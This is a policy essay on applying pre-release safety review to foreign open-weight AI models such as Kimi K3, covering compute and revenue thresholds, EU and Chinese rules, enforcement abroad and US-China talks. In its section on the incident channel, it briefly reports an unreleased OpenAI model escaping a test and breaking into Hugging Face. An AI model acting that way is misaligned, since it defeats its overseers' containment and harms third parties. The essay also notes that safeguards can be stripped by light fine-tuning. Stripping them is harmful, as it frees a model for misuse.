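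Amodei thinks open release is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

Biology looks like the strongest case for Amodei's view, and hacking a weaker one. A defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a software flaw and patch it, but nothing comparable exists for a biological virus. Still, testing would settle less than Amodei suggests. An examiner can measure how much a model helps someone carry out an attack, and perhaps how much it helps someone stop one. The balance in practice also depends on how many hospitals and small companies would use the model to defend themselves, which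 no laboratory test before release can measure. Someone would still have to decide how much attacking ability to tolerate in return for the benefits.

The objection is also stronger against a ban than against a test. A test might delay defenders' access to an open-weight model by a month, but they would never get the model only if it failed and the developer complied by keeping the weights private. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could publish the weights even then.

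### Amodei's concession

Amodei accepts the main limit of his proposal. He writes in the July post that testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". Hassabis makes a similar point less bluntly, calling the American effort a starting point for shared international standards.

Neither proposal has a mechanism for getting every capable model tested. Amodei hopes China will cooperate to a limited extent on keeping AI from being used for biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it as well. That is plausible, but the current US review doesn't cover biological weapons. The June order tests only for hacking, which both governments' intelligence services use against each other and have good reason not to share.

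## Which models a neutral threshold covers

A rule that ignores nationality needs another criterion for deciding which models it covers. American legislators have mostly used training compute and developer revenue, while the June executive order uses a classified threshold for a model's hacking ability. The choice matters for foreign models because the compute threshold that three American states have adopted appears to exclude the leading Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

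### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier model laws with nearly identical definitions. Those definitions may spread. Khan explains in the critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that OpenAI's blueprint would copy the state laws into federal law and then override the state versions. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states can create "a de facto national standard" in the meantime by passing matching laws.

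California acted first. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

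New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. New York's are in the revised RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. She signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's thresholds are in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July.

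| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency report for each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York |
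| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

None of these laws requires a developer to submit a model to the government or wait for approval. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A model card, the summary that developers usually publish alongside a model, can satisfy this requirement. The fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one would not have to pay them for ignoring these duties.

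### Developers abroad

The definitions of a developer don't mention nationality or place of business. California's law applies to "a person who has trained" a frontier model, and New York and Illinois specify that a person can be a company, a partnership or any other nongovernmental organisation. If its model is large enough, Moonshot fits that description just as OpenAI does. A laboratory that was part of a foreign government would not fit the New York or Illinois definition.

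New York's law covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Publishing weights that New Yorkers can download probably counts as deployment, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. If a New York bank ran the weights on its own servers, the model would also be operating in the state, even if its developer had never done business there. Illinois uses similar wording in its filing requirement, while California's law has no such clause.

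According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), all three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A court might hesitate to enforce the laws against a company in Beijing, but their wording doesn't exempt it. If Chinese developers fall outside the laws as written, it is because their training runs are too small.

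### Estimating training compute

Researchers usually estimate the computation used to train a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

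Only active parameters count, because most large open models now use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture, found from K3's released configuration that it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token.

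The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's earlier model, K2, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about one thirty-fourth of the states' threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, had 37 billion active parameters and, by the commonly cited figure, 14.8 trillion training tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one thirtieth of the threshold.

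K3 is harder to estimate because Moonshot AI's model card lists its active parameters but not its training tokens. By the formula, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, ten times as many as K2 used.

If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the total would be about 1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it kept the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would have trained K3 on about 50 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, notes that the company retuned that ratio for K3, so both estimates are uncertain. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which the state laws count and which Moonshot used heavily. But even if reinforcement learning doubled the higher estimate, K3 would reach only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

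| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 520 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Perhaps 1–3 × 10²⁵ | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | Unknown | No estimate | 340 trillion |
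| GLM-5.2 | 40–55 billion | Unknown | No estimate | 300–420 trillion |

The newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the range for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a comparison of open models. Both models activate fewer parameters than K3 and would need far more data to cross the threshold. Training V4 Pro on 50 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the five models is likely to be a frontier model under the state laws.

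Some American models are above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

The states could lower the threshold. The European Union's is 10²⁵, which K3 would reach with 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 had. But a threshold that low would also cover models that nobody now considers frontier. In its list of large training runs, Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. Both models are at least two years old. Epoch rates the two estimates as low-precision, but if they are roughly right, K3 may have taken less computation than GPT-4o. Any compute threshold that included K3 would then also include GPT-4o, even though K3 is a much better model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports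 that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published.

More Chinese models will cross the existing threshold over time. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer now at 3 × 10²⁵ would cross 10²⁶ in about nine months, and one at 10²⁵ in about seventeen. Chinese developers may take longer because they have trouble getting chips. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws will probably cover a leading Chinese model eventually, but by then it may be much more capable than K3.

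### What the count leaves out

Compute became a popular threshold because, for a long time, more compute reliably meant a better model. That is still true when other factors are equal, but Chinese developers have had a strong reason to change those factors.

Moonshot says K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. According to Neurohive, this means K3 reaches the same error in predicting held-out data with about 40% of the computation. A developer using K3's methods could then spend 4 × 10²⁵ operations and get roughly the result that would have taken 10²⁶ with K2's. The figure is Moonshot's own, and prediction error is only a rough guide to useful skill, but a gain in efficiency is plausible. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and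 efficiency. American export controls on chips thus encourage Chinese developers to build the kind of model that an American compute threshold misses.

Distillation makes the undercount worse. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a competitor uses 10²⁵ to train a second model on the first one's answers. The second model may have much of the first one's skill, but only the competitor's 10²⁵ operations would count under the state laws, because the original developer did the rest of the computation.

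It is unclear how much this matters for K3. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Neither estimated how much computation distillation had saved.

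Moonshot also distilled its own models. It trained nine specialised versions with reinforcement learning and then used them as teachers for the final K3. The state laws count later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but they don't make clear whether training the teachers counts towards K3.

New York's original RAISE Act also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The March revisions dropped that provision. It would have made distillation legally relevant, but it would have been awkward to apply to a suspected copy of a closed model, because a regulator would have needed to know which model the developer had copied and whether it was larger.

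Outsiders often lack the information needed to calculate even a model's training compute. Published weights reveal how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. Epoch AI infers some of its low-precision estimates from benchmark scores. This method would overstate the compute behind an efficient or distilled model, so a regulator could hardly use it to prove that such a model had exceeded the threshold. In separate work, Epoch AI compared spending on final training runs with total research compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It could do so because both companies had disclosed financial figures, but it still had to guess how long each model took to go from research to release.

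The computing counted toward a threshold can also depend on who did the training. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion further tokens, according to *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* in the newsletter recodechinaai. A regulator would add the two runs together, for a total of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If an unrelated company had done the second run, California and New York would apparently count only that company's own computing in deciding whether it was a frontier developer. A company could therefore download a model well above the threshold, remove its safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and have no duties as a developer.

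An earlier version of Illinois's SB 315 addressed this case. It said that the original developer was not responsible for a derivative made by an unaffiliated person, and that this person was a frontier developer only if they met the definition themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted both provisions without replacing them. The general definition of a frontier developer probably leads to much the same result, but a court would have to decide that.

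American companies already build on Chinese models. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Lawmakers writing a rule about foreign models would have to decide whether to cover these American products too. Under a compute threshold, they would generally count as new models with small training runs.

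### Developers that give their models away

Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies. California's legislators raised theirs from $100 million to $500 million to address objections to the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford auditors and lawyers, but a much weaker guide to how much damage its model could do, especially if the company gives the model away.

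Suppose an American cloud company earns $600 million a year from hosting a Chinese model whose weights are free to download. The cloud company did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer. The laboratory that trained it may have earned almost nothing, unless its licence entitles it to a share of the revenue. If the laboratory had kept the weights private and sold the same service itself, it would have crossed the $500 million threshold. A developer that releases its weights can therefore have lighter duties than one that keeps them private, even when their models are equally capable and popular, and even though it has less control over its model.

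The threshold counts the revenue of affiliates, so Alibaba's Qwen team could not avoid it by working in a small subsidiary. A start-up with a rich investor could stay below it, as long as the investor didn't control the start-up. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose model first brought its revenue above the threshold in 2026 would not become a large developer until 2027.

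The original RAISE Act would have handled free models better than the amended version. Mondaq's analysis notes that it classed a company as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Releasing a model for free doesn't reduce that figure. The March revisions replaced this test with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A spending test would still favour efficient developers, but it would measure spending on computing, which open-weight and closed developers both need.

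California's legislators knew that SB 53's thresholds might miss dangerous models. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold would avoid many of these gaps because it would apply regardless of how the developer produced the model or what it charged for access. But someone would have to test the model, and those involved would need some agreement on what the test should measure. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring capabilities related to hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or loss of control.

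A compute threshold also gives developers more warning, because a company can estimate its training compute before it starts but can't be sure what a model will be able to do until the model exists. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, considering how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the decision is and whether outsiders can verify it.

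For an open-weight model, capability may be easier for a foreign government to check than the number of training tokens or the developer's revenue. Anyone with enough hardware can download K3 and test it, while the token count and revenue figures are in Moonshot's own records. Unless the developer cooperates, however, the government can test the model only after the weights are public.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the threshold should move. If they fixed it at the level of the best model of mid-2026, ordinary models would probably cross it within a few years, and examiners would spend much of their time on models that no longer worried anyone. If they kept raising it to match the state of the art, a developer that stayed slightly behind would never cross it. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier at launch, and probably six. A Chinese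 company that maintained this gap could escape review even if each of its new models surpassed American ones that had needed review the year before.

Examiners can also get different results from the same model depending on its effort setting. Moonshot ran K3's launch benchmarks at maximum effort, which lets the model generate much more text while working on a problem. At a lower setting, K3 might fall below a threshold that it would exceed at maximum effort. Safety tests should use the maximum setting because an attacker would use it.

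### Kimi K3 under each threshold

Suppose all three state laws had been in full effect when Moonshot published K3's weights, and that an American cloud company hosted the model and an American start-up fine-tuned it for its own product. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the estimates above suggest that none of the three companies would have any duties. With a threshold of 10²⁵, Moonshot probably would. The cloud company still would not, because it trained nothing, and neither would the start-up unless its own training used an enormous amount of compute.

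Revenue would matter only if K3 had crossed the compute threshold. Moonshot would then have to provide the basic transparency report whatever its income. Its revenue in 2025, before K3 existed, would determine whether it also had to publish a safety framework and could face fines. The cloud company's revenue would make no difference.

Whether a capability threshold covered a model would depend on the capability. K3 would probably qualify on general ability. Neurohive reports that K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, although it did much worse on research-level physics problems.

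The evidence on K3's hacking ability is mixed. In tests described in Moonshot's technical report, K3 searched for flaws in dozens of widely used products. Human reviewers confirmed about 70% of the findings they examined, including 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a harder test that required complete working exploits, K3 solved 14 of 36 tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved eight. Moonshot described its results as a lower bound. But in a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, K3 failed to run code of its choice on a target in any of 41 tasks. K3 would therefore meet a threshold based on finding unknown flaws, but not one based on completing the attacks in the joint assessment.

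A capability threshold could also cover the start-up's version, however little training the start-up had added. That would close the gap for derivatives but create a lot of work, because developers can make thousands of them from one popular model. Lawmakers could give every derivative the same status as its parent by default, much as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. This would impose duties on many small companies whose changes had nothing to do with hacking, unless lawmakers also exempted minor modifications. Such an exemption would need careful drafting, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little training.

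## Getting a foreign developer to submit to review

Even if a threshold covered Kimi K3, the US government would have to get Moonshot to hand the model over. Congress can make rules for conduct abroad, and American courts can hear cases against foreign companies. But the US can mostly enforce its laws only within its own borders, because one country's officials may not seize property or make arrests in another without its consent.

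Congress can regulate some conduct abroad. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers because their agreements were intended to affect the American market and did. Congress could regulate a dangerous model published in Beijing on the same basis, but it would have to say clearly that the law applies abroad, because courts otherwise presume that federal laws apply only inside the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general mention of foreign commerce was not clear enough.

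That is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which relies on the same phrase. Its sponsors would be wise to add a sentence about foreign developers whose models Americans can use. Otherwise the government would have to argue that making a model available to Americans is itself conduct in the United States.

### A release without review

Suppose Congress passes a law that clearly requires any developer, wherever it is based, to submit a model above the threshold 30 days before release. The penalty is $1 million a day, the highest daily rate in the FRONTIER Act. A laboratory in Shanghai ignores the law and publishes the weights of such a model on Hugging Face and on a Chinese repository. The laboratory has no American office, but its subsidiary in Singapore sells access to the model online and earns $20 million a year from American customers.

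The government must first give the laboratory formal notice of the case. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, and accepts foreign court papers only through its Ministry of Justice, a process that often takes many months. The ministry may refuse a request it thinks infringes China's sovereignty or security, and it could argue that a regulatory fine falls outside the treaty, which covers only "civil or commercial" matters. American judges sometimes allow service by email instead, but they have disagreed about whether the treaty permits it for defendants in China.

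The court also needs jurisdiction over the laboratory. For claims under federal law, it can count the company's dealings with the whole country, and $20 million in sales to Americans would probably be enough. A laboratory that only gave its weights away would have a better defence, but the Supreme Court weakened that defence in 2025 in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*. The Court held that the Constitution limits federal courts less tightly than state courts in cases against foreign defendants, and it upheld a law specifying which conduct would expose Palestinian organisations to American lawsuits. Congress could try something similar for publishing a covered model, though the Court did not decide how far Congress could go.

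If the laboratory never responds, the judge can enter a default judgment. The Hague convention allows this six months after the government sends its papers, even without proof of delivery, as long as the government has made every reasonable effort to obtain that proof. By day 200 the fine would have reached $200 million, equal to ten years of the laboratory's American sales, and the laboratory might have released a better model.

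To collect the fine in China, the US government would need a Chinese court to enforce it. Chinese courts have recognised some American commercial judgments since 2017, but most countries' courts refuse to enforce foreign governments' penalties, including fines, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in 1825. Singapore inherited a similar rule from English law, so the laboratory's subsidiary there would be little help in collecting the fine.

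This leaves whatever the laboratory has within American reach.

| What the laboratory may have | Where the government could act | What that would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A US subsidiary | A court could seize the parent's shares in it | Real money, if the subsidiary is worth anything |
| Payments from American customers | Card processors, banks and the customers themselves | Money that has not yet left the country; the laboratory may reroute later payments |
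| A paid online service | Payment companies and other American suppliers | Loss of most American revenue, though some customers would use foreign resellers |
| Contracts with American cloud companies | The cloud company | Any licence fees it owes the laboratory |
| Shares listed in New York | The exchange and the SEC | A serious threat to the company's access to capital |
| Shares listed in Hong Kong | American investors only | Indirect pressure on the share price |
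| Weights on an American repository | The repository | Removal of that copy |
| Copies on Chinese repositories or private machines | Nobody within reach | Nothing |

In the example, a card processor might be holding two weeks of American revenue, about $770,000, when the court order arrives, so the government would collect less than half of one per cent of the fine. The laboratory would also lose its American sales, which is probably the larger penalty.

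Some Chinese developers have much more to lose in the United States than others. Alibaba has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and runs data centres in Virginia and California, so it would have to take an American judgment seriously. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research, and it has much less in the United States to seize. A penalty that depends on American assets would work best against the most international companies, and it would give the others a reason to stay out of the United States.

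Prosecutors can sometimes have a foreign company's executives arrested even when they can't enforce the law against the company itself. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at an American request in 2018, and she spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver. But that was a fraud case, and Congress would have to make skipping a review a crime before prosecutors could seek arrests for it. China also detained two Canadians within days of Meng's arrest and held them until her release. The United States might risk similar detentions over a model that had caused a disaster, but it is unlikely to do so over a late filing.

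### DeepSeek in Italy and Clearview in Europe

European regulators have already tried to enforce origin-neutral rules against unwilling foreign technology companies. On 28 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek app what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

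The order did not affect the weights, so people in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face and run it at home. This did not matter for privacy, because a model running on someone's own computer sends no data to China. It would matter to a safety regulator, because a similar order would block the app, where the developer can filter requests, but leave the unfiltered weights available.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner also turned to the app stores, reporting the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The company had not complied with an earlier request to withdraw the app or bring it into line with European law.

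DeepSeek has been more cooperative when a regulator asked for less. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over concerns that the company was not warning users clearly enough that its model could produce false information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Those changes take very little effort, so delaying a flagship model by a month and letting a rival government's experts examine it would be a much bigger concession.

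Clearview AI shows how hard it is to collect fines from a foreign company. The New York company built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet and sells searches to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the wider European Union and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said it was looking at whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb said Clearview was still ignoring the European authorities and filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

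Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal threw out the fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back, so the dispute had not yet reached the question of collecting the fine.

When people in Illinois sued Clearview under the state's biometric privacy law, it settled, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved terms that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company. An American court could bind Clearview because its assets and managers were in the United States, whereas the court with comparable power over a Chinese laboratory is in China.

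Brazil had more success with X, formerly Twitter. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute over blocking accounts, and the Supreme Court suspended the service because the company no longer had a legal representative in the country. The court also took money for unpaid fines from the bank accounts of X and of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. X appointed a representative and paid, and the service returned in October. Brazil could apply this pressure because Starlink had money in Brazilian banks and because X needs a continuous connection to its users, whereas people can run downloaded model weights without any connection to the laboratory that made them.

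### The European AI Act

The European Union has the most comprehensive origin-neutral rules for AI models now in force. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, as does selling access to it.

Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also give technical documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators. A provider outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before releasing the model, which gives officials someone to contact within their own territory. The representative keeps the documents, answers the regulators and must end the arrangement if it believes the provider is breaking the law.

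The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or number of users, so the duties can cover efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold would miss.

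Open-source models are partly exempt from the documentation duties and the requirement to appoint an authorised representative. The exemption applies only if the model doesn't have systemic risk and its licence is genuinely open. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that restrict users above a certain size or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. A 2026 joint report by the House of Representatives' homeland security committee and its select committee on China notes that licences for newer Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that adds such a term probably loses the exemption, even if everyone else can download the weights freely.

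The stricter rules probably cover K3, because rough estimates of its training compute are at or above the European threshold. If those estimates are right, Moonshot should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative and assessed K3's risks.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. Models already on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount keeps the penalty meaningful for developers that give most of their work away, since 3% would be only €3 million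 for a laboratory with €100 million in revenue.

Four months is too short to show whether Brussels can collect from an unwilling developer in China. Early signs of cooperation are poor. When the Commission published the first signatories of its voluntary code of practice in August 2025, they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. That doesn't prove the Chinese companies were breaking the law, because a developer can comply without signing, and Meta also refused to sign.

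The European law also requires less than the American proposals it resembles. Developers test their own models, and no official has to approve a model before release. A laboratory can comply without giving a foreign government its unreleased weights, which makes the law easier for a Chinese company to accept. But the Commission may learn that a model is dangerous only after thousands of people have downloaded it.

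Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe takes over the developer's duties. This stops the exclusion from becoming an easy way around the law. But the rule covers only developers that formally exclude the EU, and a developer can instead keep the EU in its licence and ignore the Commission's letters.

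### What China requires before release

China already reviews AI services before they reach its public. Under rules from 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion in China must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the testing checks political content. The rules also apply to foreign services, and the authorities can block those that don't comply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models to the public in mainland China, so Chinese officials have some experience with foreign developers declining to meet an origin-neutral rule. China did not write these rules for model weights that a laboratory publishes for users abroad.

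The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes meetings about possible limits on overseas access between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the meetings said the limits covered both closed and more open models, though they might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested three tiers of control for open-source AI. Basic tools would need only a filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly or could release them only inside China.

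Three months later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a formal proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the 40 and would need permission to export the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

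Companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the list was final. They must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and must describe the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. That form suits a contract with one customer better than a file anyone can download, but DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly completed it for open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes this report to a social media account affiliated with state television. The account also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that access through websites, apps and other online services would not count as an export. According to the same article, the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases.

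China's proposed export bans are narrower than the headlines suggest. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state newspaper, says they cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says that tools that generate malicious code would also be banned, while tools for finding vulnerabilities would be restricted. Yet the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went public as these controls were proposed, and the House committees say that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model able to build complete exploits on its own, at about the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. If a general-purpose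 model that can do this still gets an automatic licence, the ban on malicious-code tools would cover very little.

Beijing's controls also end at publication, because the October notice exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. China can stop a laboratory from publishing weights, which no American regulator can do, but it has no more power than Washington to recall them once they are public.

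The controls could get in the way of American review. Sending unreleased weights to CAISI might count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which the laboratory would have to register beforehand. If the final list restricted that technology, the laboratory would need permission, which Beijing could refuse. Testing through an online service might avoid this, since such access is exempt according to the government-linked account. CAISI would then have to trust the laboratory to switch off its filters and to provide the same model for testing that it later published.

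### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A Chinese laboratory would be much more likely to accept an American test if its own government agreed to it. Amodei has said that testing would work only if Beijing agreed to it.

As a first step, Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

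The incident channel helps most with closed or unreleased models, and much less with weights that strangers are already using. In the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The channel seems to be meant for cases like this, which involved an American company's own system. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had no control over the attack and may have learned of it from the news, so it could hardly have warned its government in time to be useful.

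The talks touched on testing. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more modest than a common test, because each country could compare methods without requiring anything of its own developers.

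In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main announced result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should let AI act on its own in major military operations. This extends Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that earlier agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. Both are promises about how governments will use AI, and neither requires a company to have a model tested. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

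### What each side would want from common tests

China has reasons to want some checks. In July, Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Beijing could learn something about what American models can do from a shared testing arrangement, which could also help Chinese companies sell to customers abroad who worry about safety. The United States would see Chinese open-weight models while their release could still be delayed. Neither government wants criminals to use AI to attack its banks or make a biological weapon.

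But each government would be asking for something it is reluctant to give. Washington's review leaves out open-weight models, so American negotiators would be asking Beijing to hold back Chinese releases while Nvidia could publish freely. China also can't adopt a standard it hasn't seen, and the framework and the hacking threshold are both secret. Beijing has promoted open models as a way to spread Chinese technology, and a delay that seems minor to an American company with a closed product could weaken that strategy.

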